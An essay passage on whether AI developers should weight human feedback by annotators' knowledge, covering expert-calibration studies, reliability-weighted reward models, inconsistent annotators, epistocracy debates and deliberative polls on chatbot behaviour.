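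The condition that matters most for preferences is that the question has a right answer. If a user says she would rather check every invoice herself, what would make her answer right? One possibility is that it matches what she would want if she knew the facts. But then each user has her own right answer, and a formula for finding a single right answer from many votes doesn't apply. (Nor could any weights have changed the outcome for the five users who all wanted to pay at once, three of them by mistake.)

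### Weighting forecasters by their record

Forecasting offers some of the best evidence on whether weighting works in practice, because researchers can check forecasts against what happened. The mathematician Roger Cooke set out a widely used method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Experts answer the questions the researcher wants answered, such as how often a certain type of dam fails, and also calibration questions from their field whose answers the researcher already knows. For each question, they give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

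A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges contain the true value about nine times in ten. Very wide ranges are likely to contain the true value but are useless, so Cooke multiplies each expert's calibration score by a score for how narrow their ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights across 33 studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. That test is too easy, because the weights already reflect how well each expert answered those questions.

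Robert Clemen had already made this objection in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008). He left out one calibration question at a time, set the weights with the others, and checked the forecast for the missing question. Across 14 studies he found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against his method. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question.

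Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted forecasts were better calibrated. Cooke has an interest in his own method doing well, but 26 out of 33 is hard to explain by luck.

Economists who combine forecasts have long found that a simple average often does as well as one with carefully estimated weights. A likely reason is that errors in estimating the weights offset the gain from weighting.

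Weighting people by tested accuracy probably improves results modestly on questions like those in the test. For example, a payment company could test fraud analysts on old invoices and give the most accurate ones more influence on its estimate of next year's fraud. When the decision is whether to release a powerful AI model, nobody can write calibration questions about past AI catastrophes, and a good record on short-range questions may not carry over to the risks of release.

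Cooke's method also applies only to quantities that someone could in principle measure. It could improve an estimate of how often a dam fails, but no calibration question could test a judgement about how much danger the people living below the dam should accept.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

AI developers often have no answer key for their annotators' judgements. They can still estimate who is reliable from the way people's answers fit together, using a method that the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It works in a loop:

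1. The researcher takes a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority's.
2. She compares each annotator's answers with the provisional ones and records how often that annotator makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a fake invoice genuine.
3. She uses these records to calculate how probable each answer is for each item, which gives more influence to annotators with fewer mistakes.
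4. She repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose we estimate from the records that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first calls an invoice fake and the other two call it genuine. If fake and genuine invoices are equally common, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for a fake invoice and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for a genuine one. The invoice is therefore 80% likely to be fake, even though most of the annotators called it genuine.

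Developers can build something similar into a reward model. As Liu and colleagues explain, they add a reliability number, β, for each annotator to the standard formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

A β of 1 leaves the formula unchanged, so a one-point lead gives A a 73% chance. With a β of 3 this rises to 95%, and with a β of zero it is 50%, whatever the scores. Training estimates each annotator's β along with the scores, and an annotator with a β near zero has almost no effect on the scores. Some newer versions let β vary with the topic, which seems sensible because a fraud analyst may know nothing about poisons.

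Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combined Dawid and Skene's approach with Direct Preference Optimization and two similar training methods. For each pair of outputs, they estimated which one the annotators preferred, and they dropped the pair if a tie was most likely. The remaining pairs had more influence on training if the more reliable annotators agreed about them. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 1, a unanimous vote by five equally reliable annotators scores 1, while a vote of three to two scores only 0.03. (A further adjustment gives every remaining pair a weight of at least one half.)

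Huang and colleagues tested reliability weights with two small models, two datasets and three measures of performance. The weights improved 32 of the 36 results, but only 15 of the gains were statistically significant. Most of the gains were small. For example, with Direct Preference Optimization and a Llama 3 model, the share of answers that beat a competitor's on one benchmark rose from 39.5% to 40.7%. The largest gains came with the SimPO method, which performed poorly on one of the datasets. On that dataset, the same model's share rose from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% it had scored before any of this training.

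These gains are weak evidence that the annotators given more weight knew more. The annotators judged helpfulness, not risk, and AI models judged the benchmark results. Huang and colleagues also found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had judged too few outputs for those scores to be stable.

### When agreement stands in for accuracy

An annotator looks reliable in these calculations if she tends to agree with the others, especially those who look reliable themselves. This is reasonable for invoices, because accurate people will agree about which ones are fake. But people can also agree because they share a taste or a moral view.

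Suppose 70 of 100 annotators think an agent may pay small bills without asking, and the other 30 think it should always ask. All 100 have read the same fraud figures. The 30 will disagree with the majority about almost every output that involves this choice, so they will get low reliability scores. If each person has only one score, the 30 will also lose influence on other questions, including any they know more about than the majority does.

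Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", although they say they don't mean to force one objectively correct answer. Their method classed 29% of the pairs in one dataset as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. Dropping the tied pairs removes noise where annotators were careless, but it also removes disagreements about values from the training data.

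Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further by giving each annotator a number that can fall below zero. The number rises if her choices agree with the scores the reward model has learned so far, and moves towards zero if they seem unrelated. If her choices consistently oppose the scores, the number becomes negative, and training then counts each of her choices as a vote for the other option.

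Hosseini and colleagues designed this method for saboteurs and tested it on simulated control tasks where they knew what good behaviour was. In artificial tests with a reliable majority, it got the direction of the scores right about 99% of the time. But if a developer used it on the annotators who disagree about small bills, it could count the minority's "always ask" as support for paying without asking.

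The majority has an advantage here only because it is larger. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the model would fit the annotators' choices equally well if all the scores and trust numbers were reversed. If 70 annotators wanted the agent to ask and 30 were happy for it to pay, the 30 would look like the saboteurs.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) studied how to train one model for several types of user with different tastes in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They proved that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of the types' scores gives a well-defined goal. They recommend the plain average, because weighing people unequally "requires strong justifications".

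Ordinary training doesn't necessarily achieve even this. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of people who want summaries of a text.

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

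The medium summary has the lowest average, but Direct Preference Optimization would rank it first because two of the three groups prefer it to the short summary and two prefer it to the long one. A comparison records only which summary someone prefers, so the strong feelings of the first two groups have little effect on the ranking.

They also proved that a developer can't recover the average from anonymous comparisons. To count people equally in this sense, the developer needs to know something about who gave which answers, as it would to weight them by knowledge.

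### Answers without an opinion behind them

A developer that weights people's answers, whether equally or by knowledge, assumes that they had a preference to report. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and people may give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

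Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes in the kind of data developers use to train AI. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases in which someone scored the same model's answer to the same prompt twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including all those involving greetings and other routine exchanges. Another 14 looked like preferences people had formed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgement. They also cover only cases where people had been inconsistent, so we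 can't use them to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words. About 17% of the time, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

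Ignorance may explain part of this. Gaps above 30 points occurred in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts and 22% for a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, but in only 5% for a pair about the education of bank executives. Someone who doesn't know how a reactor works may not notice that two technical requests are equivalent. But hardly anyone thought the questions about executives were harmful, which left little room for the ratings to differ.

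### Do steadier annotators judge differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues compared annotators by calculating an inconsistency ratio. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated how much those ratings varied, then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings.

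If someone's ratings of self-harm prompts have a variance of 300, and random sets of her ratings have an average variance of 600, her ratio for self-harm is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means her ratings vary about as much within the theme as in general. Most people's average ratio was below 1.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave prompts harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between people's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Because the less consistent annotators were more permissive as a group, adding more people like them would not cancel out the difference.

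Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, since developers often have only a few judgements of each item. Each panel classed a prompt as harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. They report that filtering out the less steady annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they give different counts, with 17 prompts flipping when only the steadier half voted and 11 when only the less steady half did. They don't reconcile these counts with the 18.6%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

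The steadier annotators may have noticed dangers that the others missed, or their ratio may be low because they made fewer distinctions. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm, but varies her ratings elsewhere, will look very steady. Another who gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a parent's question about warning signs will look inconsistent, although she has good reason to rate them differently.

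Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering would improve the trained model. Filtering would probably make the model more cautious, and whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much one values caution.

Looking at annotators' backgrounds would probably not help a developer find steady ones. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and several other characteristics, and none was a useful predictor. The estimated effect of education on the ratio was 0.008, smaller than its standard error of 0.009. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variation as differences between people, so how steady someone was depended more on the theme than on the person.

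None of those characteristics was a test of what people knew about the risks they were rating, and inconsistent answers don't necessarily show ignorance. A user who wrongly believes that her bank refunds every mistake may choose "pay at once" every time a researcher asks. A fraud analyst may change his answer from one week to the next because he knows the arguments on both sides and finds the decision close. A company that gave more weight to consistent answers would count the user's mistaken preference more than the analyst's informed one.

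Checking for non-attitudes is still worthwhile, because a developer can't learn what a person wants from answers that change at random. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With 15 to 20 repeated items per person, a developer can identify people who answer more or less at random. A "don't know" option would also help, since adding one to a survey can greatly change the pattern of answers.

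### Do experts give the same answers?

Weighting by knowledge would be simpler if experts agreed about how AI should behave. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together discussing the scales and practising on examples.

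Agreement was poor on all eight. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. The correlations ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range to between 0.22 and 0.56, which is still fair at best.

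The psychiatrists agreed least about boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was −0.20, so they agreed less than they would have by chance. The strictest psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and scored 332 of the 360 responses at 2. The most lenient one was satisfied if a response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 responses that the lenient psychiatrist scored at 4, the strict one scored 163 at 2, so averaging their scores would give those 163 responses a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

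In interviews, the three psychiatrists all drew on professional experience but differed about what mattered most. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried about responses so cold that the user would close the chat and never ask for help again. The third cared most about whether a response suited the user's culture and stage of life.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses involving suicidal thoughts than about those involving attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, where less is at stake. The gap was only 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

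Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent a whole profession, and Jafari and colleagues call for other panels to repeat the study. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from psychiatrists who would have scored the same response differently a week later. The intraclass correlation is also low when the responses are all of similar quality. No laypeople rated the responses, so we can't tell from this study whether experts agree more than other people do. Still, carelessness can't easily explain 163 scores of 2 against 4.

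A developer that gave psychiatrists extra weight would still have to choose between their approaches. Even on a question of fact, their knowledge may not justify giving them much weight. One of the three said that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk. If that were their accuracy on a yes-or-no question, Nitzan and Paroush's formula would give each a weight of 0.16, less than half the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time.

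Jafari and colleagues recommend measuring experts' agreement separately for each quality and averaging their scores only where they agree enough. Where they don't, experts would state their approach before they start, and the developer would keep their scores separate. A person would review the responses that divided experts most. Jafari and colleagues also note that patients, carers and community health workers may have their own views of what a good response is.

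## Is it unfair to give less informed people less say?

Giving more weight to accurate forecasters can improve an estimate of how often an AI system will cause harm. But when the question is whether people should have to accept that harm, unequal weights also affect whose wishes win out, so they could be unfair even if they led to better decisions.

Political philosophers have long argued over *epistocracy*, government that gives more power to people with special competence. According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), the standard view among theorists of democracy is that it is unjustifiable. The arguments for it are still worth taking seriously.

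### Extra votes for the educated

The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held in *Considerations on Representative Government* that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice, but that an equal voice was "a totally different proposition". When two people with a joint interest in something disagree about it, one of them has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust if that was the person with better judgement.

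Mill suggested giving two or more votes to graduates, members of the professions and people in occupations he thought required more intelligence, such as banking. Anyone else, however poor, could earn the extra votes by passing an exam. He opposed extra votes for the rich, because wealth depends too much on luck. In his view, people have a right to feel insulted if they get no vote, but only a fool would be offended that wiser people have more votes.

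Mill did not apply this to private matters. He thought that if something concerns only one person, she may follow her own opinion, however much wiser someone else is. So even Mill would presumably let a user decide whether her payment agent may spend her money without asking.

He also insisted that the people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else put together, because they could then run the country for their own benefit. In the earlier example of 100 users choosing a default setting, giving each of the 20 informed users five votes would break this rule, because they would have 100 votes against the other users' 80.

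### A right to competent decisions

The philosopher Jason Brennan starts his argument with the people who have to live with a decision. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan, 2011), he imagines a jury that ignores the evidence, one that relies on conspiracy theories, and one that convicts a man for being a Muslim. Punishing anyone on such a verdict would be unjust, even if the verdict happened to be correct.

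Brennan generalises this into a *competence principle*: it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent people. Governments do all of these things, and voters choose governments, so each vote is a small amount of power over other people. Brennan says we have a basic right to run our own lives but not other people's. He would let people vote only if they could show they were competent, perhaps by passing an exam similar to a driving test.

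Someone who might be poisoned could make the same complaint about a poll on the household chemicals question, because her safety would depend on people who have never considered how a chatbot's answer could be misused.

One reply is that a large group can choose well even if most of its members know little, because their mistakes cancel out. Brennan doubts that this happens in real elections. He cites Scott Althaus, who estimated what Americans would want if they were fully informed and found systematic differences from what they actually want, which random mistakes would not produce.

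But Brennan's jury analogy also suggests another remedy, which is to inform people and then give them equal say. As he notes, American courts pick potential jurors at random from the adults in an area and disqualify only some, for bias or certain kinds of incompetence. Nobody expects jurors to know about the case beforehand. They hear the evidence, and then each has one vote.

### "What makes you boss?"

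David Estlund agrees that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) he denies that this entitles them to more power. Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, he argues, they would have no right to impose it on everyone else. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he adds that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent rather than her expertise.

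Estlund thinks expertise can justify political power only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise. This range excludes people whose views are crazy or vicious, but includes many whose views are simply wrong. He suspects that no ranking of citizens by political knowledge would pass this test.

Brennan replies that he is saying only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. This avoids the fallacy, but in practice it is hard to take power from some people without giving more to others. If 80 out of 100 people lose their say, each of the other 20 has 5% of the influence instead of 1%.

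Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that a voting exam would fail Estlund's test, because reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. But he says voting ages fail it too. A well-informed 17-year-old can't vote, while a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan can, and Brennan regards this as a fairly minor injustice. He thinks an exam would be about as unjust as a voting age, and that letting incompetent people vote is worse.

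Unlike the exam, a voting age treats people alike over a lifetime, because everyone is a child for the same number of years. Brennan points out that almost anyone could study for the exam, but some people would probably fail it all their lives.

*Authority and Expertise* offers an argument against rule by experts that doesn't depend on Estlund's test. Obeying an expert makes sense if it makes up for a person's unreliability, but not if she faces much the same problem in deciding which expert to follow. Someone who can't judge whether an AI model is dangerous may be just as unable to judge which of two AI researchers to believe when they disagree.

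But people sometimes know whom to trust. Brennan mentions Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but knows that her clever and reasonable sister supports one of them. Sally might vote well by following her sister, even if she would fail the exam.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people affected by an AI system could hand their say to someone else, who could pass it on in turn. If 40 users asked a fraud analyst to answer for them, his answer would count 41 times. This would give his knowledge more influence without anyone declaring the 40 users unfit to answer.

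### What else the knowledgeable have in common

Estlund's other objection is that educated people may share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education. Researchers can adjust for differences of race, class, gender and religion, but there may be other differences that nobody has noticed yet. Estlund thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could suspect this, and he doesn't claim that it is true.

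In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens argue more generally that selecting voters by their observed competence will often produce a biased group. Suppose that 1,000 people out of 10,000 pass a test on AI, and that most of them work in the industry. They judge most questions about AI better than other people do. But because they trust their colleagues too much, each is right only 45% of the time about whether companies will keep their safety promises, while everyone else is right 55% of the time. If people's mistakes are otherwise independent, a majority of those who passed would almost always be wrong on this question, while a majority of all 10,000 would almost always be right.

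Brennan answers two versions of the objection in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* Some critics say unequal representation is unfair in itself, and he replies that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for all. Others say epistocracy would harm people who are already disadvantaged. He thinks this second objection relies on questionable assumptions about the facts, and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the problem altogether.

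In one such form, everyone votes, gives some personal details and takes a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would have chosen if everyone had done well on the test. This method corrects for low knowledge rather than weighting votes by it, and each social group counts in proportion to its size. But it assumes that if poor people who do badly on the test learned more, they would want what poor people who do well want. The two groups may differ in ways other than knowledge.

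Brennan also compares voting to surgery. He argues that if past oppression keeps some groups out of medical school, the injustice is the oppression, not the rule that surgeons need a medical degree. The comparison is weaker than it looks because people use votes to fight oppression, so a group that loses its votes because its schools are bad also loses a way to improve those schools.

### Being seen to count equally

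The philosopher Thomas Christiano offers a different defence of equal votes, which *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020) summarises. He argues that justice requires society to advance everyone's interests equally, but people disagree about what that involves, and everyone's understanding is limited and biased. A government therefore has to treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves, rather than simply assure them that it is looking after them equally. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano says that a democratic assembly does this by giving each person an equal say.

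Suppose a company told 80 users that their answers counted for a fifth as much as those of better-informed users. The 80 might well wonder whether their interests also counted for a fifth as much. Someone who has often seen experts overlook people like her has good reason to mind, although Mill thought only a fool would mind better-informed people having more say.

Estlund thinks that visible equality isn't enough and that the quality of decisions has to matter too. He also argues that tossing a coin would be as fair as voting. One answer is that a vote lets people speak up for their interests, which a coin toss doesn't. Still, someone harmed by a foolish decision may find little comfort in having had an equal say in it. Christiano also accepts that voters need a minimum of competence, which is already a small departure from equality.

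His argument is strongest when a decision determines whose interests take priority. It gives us little reason to count everyone's guesses equally when engineers want to know how often an agent pays fake invoices. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, Jeffrey defends giving power to institutions with expertise in non-political subjects that become politically relevant. A public body that measured how often AI systems fail would fit this description, as long as it didn't also decide how many failures people must accept.

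### Are survey answers like votes?

Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic norms should apply to feedback on AI. They mention that people might be given unequal weight because some are more experienced or because some may have influenced one another.

The arguments for and against giving less informed voters less say are both weaker when applied to annotators. An election result binds everyone and the government enforces it, but a company can ignore what an annotator says. Her uninformed answer doesn't force anyone to do anything, and a company that gives it less weight hasn't made her a second-class citizen.

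Yet an annotator may have far more influence than a voter. The 115 annotators for Anthropic's 2022 dataset each supplied, on average, nearly 1% of the comparisons. Most people who use or are affected by an AI model have no part in choosing its annotators, so they could reasonably demand that the annotators be informed about questions of fact.

The competence principle applies above all to the company, since it makes the decision. If it knew a model was dangerous but released it because most respondents liked it, the company couldn't excuse itself by saying it had counted everyone's preferences equally.

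Estlund's question also applies to the company. It probably knows more about its model than anyone else, but this gives it no authority over people the model endangers. Bystanders haven't agreed to anything, whereas users have at least agreed to the company's terms.

In Coyne's terms, a company that presents people's answers as an exercise of authority should give them an equal say. If it is only gathering evidence, it may give some answers more weight, but it should say so.

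### Risks that people didn't choose

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks on whose behalf an AI agent takes risks. It could act for its user and match her attitude to risk, or it could act for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once. Some people argue that overriding users' choices would be paternalistic, but Thoma replies that this is true only if the choice was rightly the user's to make. How much danger a self-driving car poses to pedestrians, for example, is not for its owner alone to decide.

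A regulator may also see the same risk differently. Suppose ten million car owners choose a slightly faster setting, which gives each car a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a pedestrian. Each owner may consider the risk negligible, but about ten pedestrians will die every year. Thoma argues that anyone who takes this wider view should want each agent to choose the option with the best average result, because this will almost certainly produce the best total.

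That reasoning works for separate accidents, which average out over many cars, but not for a single catastrophe that would harm everyone at once. A good total also doesn't show that pedestrians have agreed to the danger.

When a pedestrian says she doesn't want self-driving cars near her children, she may be overestimating the risk. But she is also saying that other people shouldn't endanger her family for their own convenience, and an engineer who corrects her estimate hasn't answered that objection.

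If a decision is one person's alone to make, her refusal should settle it, as an ill-informed patient's refusal of treatment does. Suppose a man wants his AI agent to read his neighbour's medical records. Even if she refuses because of a silly rumour, her mistake doesn't entitle anyone to overrule her.

### When one person's fear costs other people's lives

When people share a risk, one person's refusal can't always decide whether they take it. Suppose a city of a million people wants an AI system to dispatch its ambulances. The system would prevent 20 deaths a year, but its failures would cause one death every ten years. One resident has heard that such systems kill thousands of people, and she refuses to be exposed to this one.

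The city can't run the system for everyone but her. If her refusal were binding, about 20 more people would die every year because of her mistake. She would also be in more danger, since the system lowers each resident's yearly risk of death by 20 in a million and adds only 0.1 in a million. She has no right to stop the system, but the city owes her an honest explanation and should try to reduce her fear, which is itself a harm, as in Happyville.

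This conclusion doesn't depend on giving her less say for being uninformed, since a resident who knew all the figures and still objected would have no veto either.

Suppose instead that the system prevents 20 deaths a year elsewhere by moving ambulances away from a village of 1,000 people, where one more person then dies each year. Each villager's yearly risk rises by 1 in 1,000, while everyone else's falls by about 1 in 50,000. Total deaths still fall by 19 a year, but each villager's risk rises about 50 times as much as anyone else's falls.

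It is hard to say whether the city should go by the total or by the size of each person's complaint. On either view, the strength of the villagers' complaint depends on what the system does to them, not on whether they understand the software or judge the odds correctly. Before overriding the villagers, the city should see whether it could keep an ambulance near the village and still save most of the other lives.

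Equal votes wouldn't protect the villagers, because they make up only a thousandth of the population. Tan and colleagues discuss ways to protect people in this position. For example, developers could give copyright holders a veto, even though most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. They could also choose annotators from the people most directly affected by a harm, or even follow the person who objects most strongly.

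The last of these would be dangerous in the ambulance case, because the person who objects most strongly may be the one who believed the rumour. Tan and colleagues favour standards that developers can justify to each person on grounds nobody can reasonably reject. The villagers can reasonably reject a plan that takes away their ambulances if a slightly different plan would do nearly as well, but the resident who believed the rumour has no comparable objection.

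### Knowledge that comes from exposure

People who bear a risk are not always less informed about it. Tan and colleagues cite research for the claim that those most affected by a harm tend to know more about its effects. They warn that if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. Giving everyone equal weight could then let the majority outvote the few who recognise the problem.

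Weighting by knowledge would sometimes favour the people at risk over engineers. A woman who has escaped a violent partner may see at once how he could use an AI agent that finds people's addresses, while an engineer may never have thought of it.

But exposure doesn't always bring knowledge. Someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected may never find out why. If exposed people had a claim only because of what they know, those who had no idea they were in danger would have none, even though they may need protection most. So it is better to treat exposure and knowledge as separate reasons for listening to people.

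### Who sets the test?

Any system of weighting needs someone to decide what counts as knowledge. Brennan imagines an election between a candidate who would help the economy but undermine civil liberties and one who would do the opposite. An economics exam would disqualify some voters who reasonably think that liberty matters more in this election and that they don't need to know economics to choose.

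Mill's list of occupations shows how easily prejudice affects decisions about who gets more say. He assumed that an employer is on average more intelligent than a labourer because the employer works with his head. Yet the labourer may know much better which machines injure people. Similarly, a test of knowledge about AI would favour engineers if it covered how developers train models, and victims of online abuse if it covered how abusers use them.

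The people who set a test may also want a particular result. Southern US states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting. Brennan admits that a governing party could use a voting exam to exclude its opponents, and that interest groups might fight to control the agency in charge. He would trust Denmark more than Italy to run a good exam, but thinks Italy has a greater need for one. He suggests trying the idea in one American state first.

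AI developers often write the questions, hold the records of what went wrong and profit from some answers more than others. Tan and colleagues point out that even developers with public-spirited missions face market pressure, because they must raise capital. If customers prefer a payment agent that rarely interrupts them, its developer has a reason to think that users who want it to ask before paying are misinformed.

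Correction can be abused as well. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether someone could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback on purpose.

A developer could do this even if all its corrections were true. Suppose 550 out of 1,000 users want the agent to ask first. Of these, 100 overestimate the rate of fraud and would switch if they knew the true rate. Another 100 users want the agent to pay at once but underestimate the rate, and would switch the other way if they knew it.

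| | Ask first | Pay at once |
|---|---|---|
| As users answered | 550 | 450 |
| After correcting only those who overestimate fraud | 450 | 550 |
| After correcting everyone | 550 | 450 |

If the developer corrects only the users who are too worried, "pay at once" wins. Outsiders might not notice anything wrong, because each correction would prove accurate if checked.

A developer that wants others to trust its corrections should choose which beliefs to check before it sees the answers, and correct overestimates of the risk as well as underestimates. It should also publish the uncorrected totals and let someone with no stake in the result make the corrections.

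Weighting preferences by knowledge has a similar problem, because the developer controls much of what people can know. If it keeps its accident records secret, its own staff will do best on any test of what those records contain. It would be unfair for the developer to give other people less say for not knowing what it refused to tell them.

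## Can people be informed instead of being outweighed?

A developer that has records of its agent's mistakes can also publish them. If people read those records before answering a survey, they don't have to guess the risk, and nobody has to decide whose preferences count for less. Researchers have tried several ways of informing people about AI before asking what they want. The most thorough is the deliberative poll, which surveys a representative sample before and after its members learn about an issue and discuss it.

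### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. In October 2023 Stanford and Meta, the owner of Facebook, used it to study public views on how AI chatbots should behave, with separate events in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps.

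1. A polling company surveyed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part.
2. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the surveys but not deliberate.
3. Participants received a briefing with arguments for and against 38 proposals. An advisory committee had checked it.
4. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers and encouraged quiet people to talk.
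5. The groups agreed on questions, and panels of experts with competing views answered them.
6. Participants and the control group took the survey again.

The control group shows how much opinions would have changed without the event. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 40% to 52% among participants and from 41% to 45% in the control group. News stories might explain the control group's 4-point rise, which leaves 8 of the participants' 12 points for the event.

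This comparison is imperfect because only 39% of the people invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the final survey. People who are keen to spend a weekend discussing AI may also change their minds more easily than others.

### What people learned in a weekend

These are some of the participants' answers, before subtracting any change in the control group.

| Share of participants, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
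|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| Knew how chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| Knew what data language models learn from | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |
| Thought AI has a positive impact | 77.6% → 81.7% | 56.4% → 61.0% | 65.8% → 74.6% | 49.8% → 54.4% |
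| Opposed using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person | 44.2% → 52.3% | 62.0% → 64.1% | 66.9% → 67.2% | 53.4% → 55.0% |

People learned something from the briefing, but less than one might hope. It contained the answers to all five of the poll's knowledge questions, but on the three shown here, the only majority that knew the answer afterwards was in Germany, on the question about hallucinations (false or nonsensical outputs). None of the five questions was about how often chatbots cause harm, so we can't tell whether participants understood the size of any risk.

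The last row concerns harm to someone else, the person who doesn't know that a chatbot is helping to write the messages. Opposition rose by 8 points in Brazil and barely moved elsewhere. Brazilians also gained the least knowledge overall, so other people's arguments, rather than the facts in the briefing, may have changed their minds.

Chang and colleagues point out that an unchanged opinion is also informative, because the person has kept it after hearing the arguments against it. In the United States, people who had used chatbots were 20 to 30 points more likely than non-users to say that people should be free to use them however they like, including for romance. This gap narrowed only slightly after the briefing. If non-users had objected mainly because they lacked the facts in it, the gap should have narrowed more.

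### Agents that ask before acting

Later polls covered AI agents, including one in October 2024 with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see what the agents were doing, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still found technical points such as hallucinations difficult.

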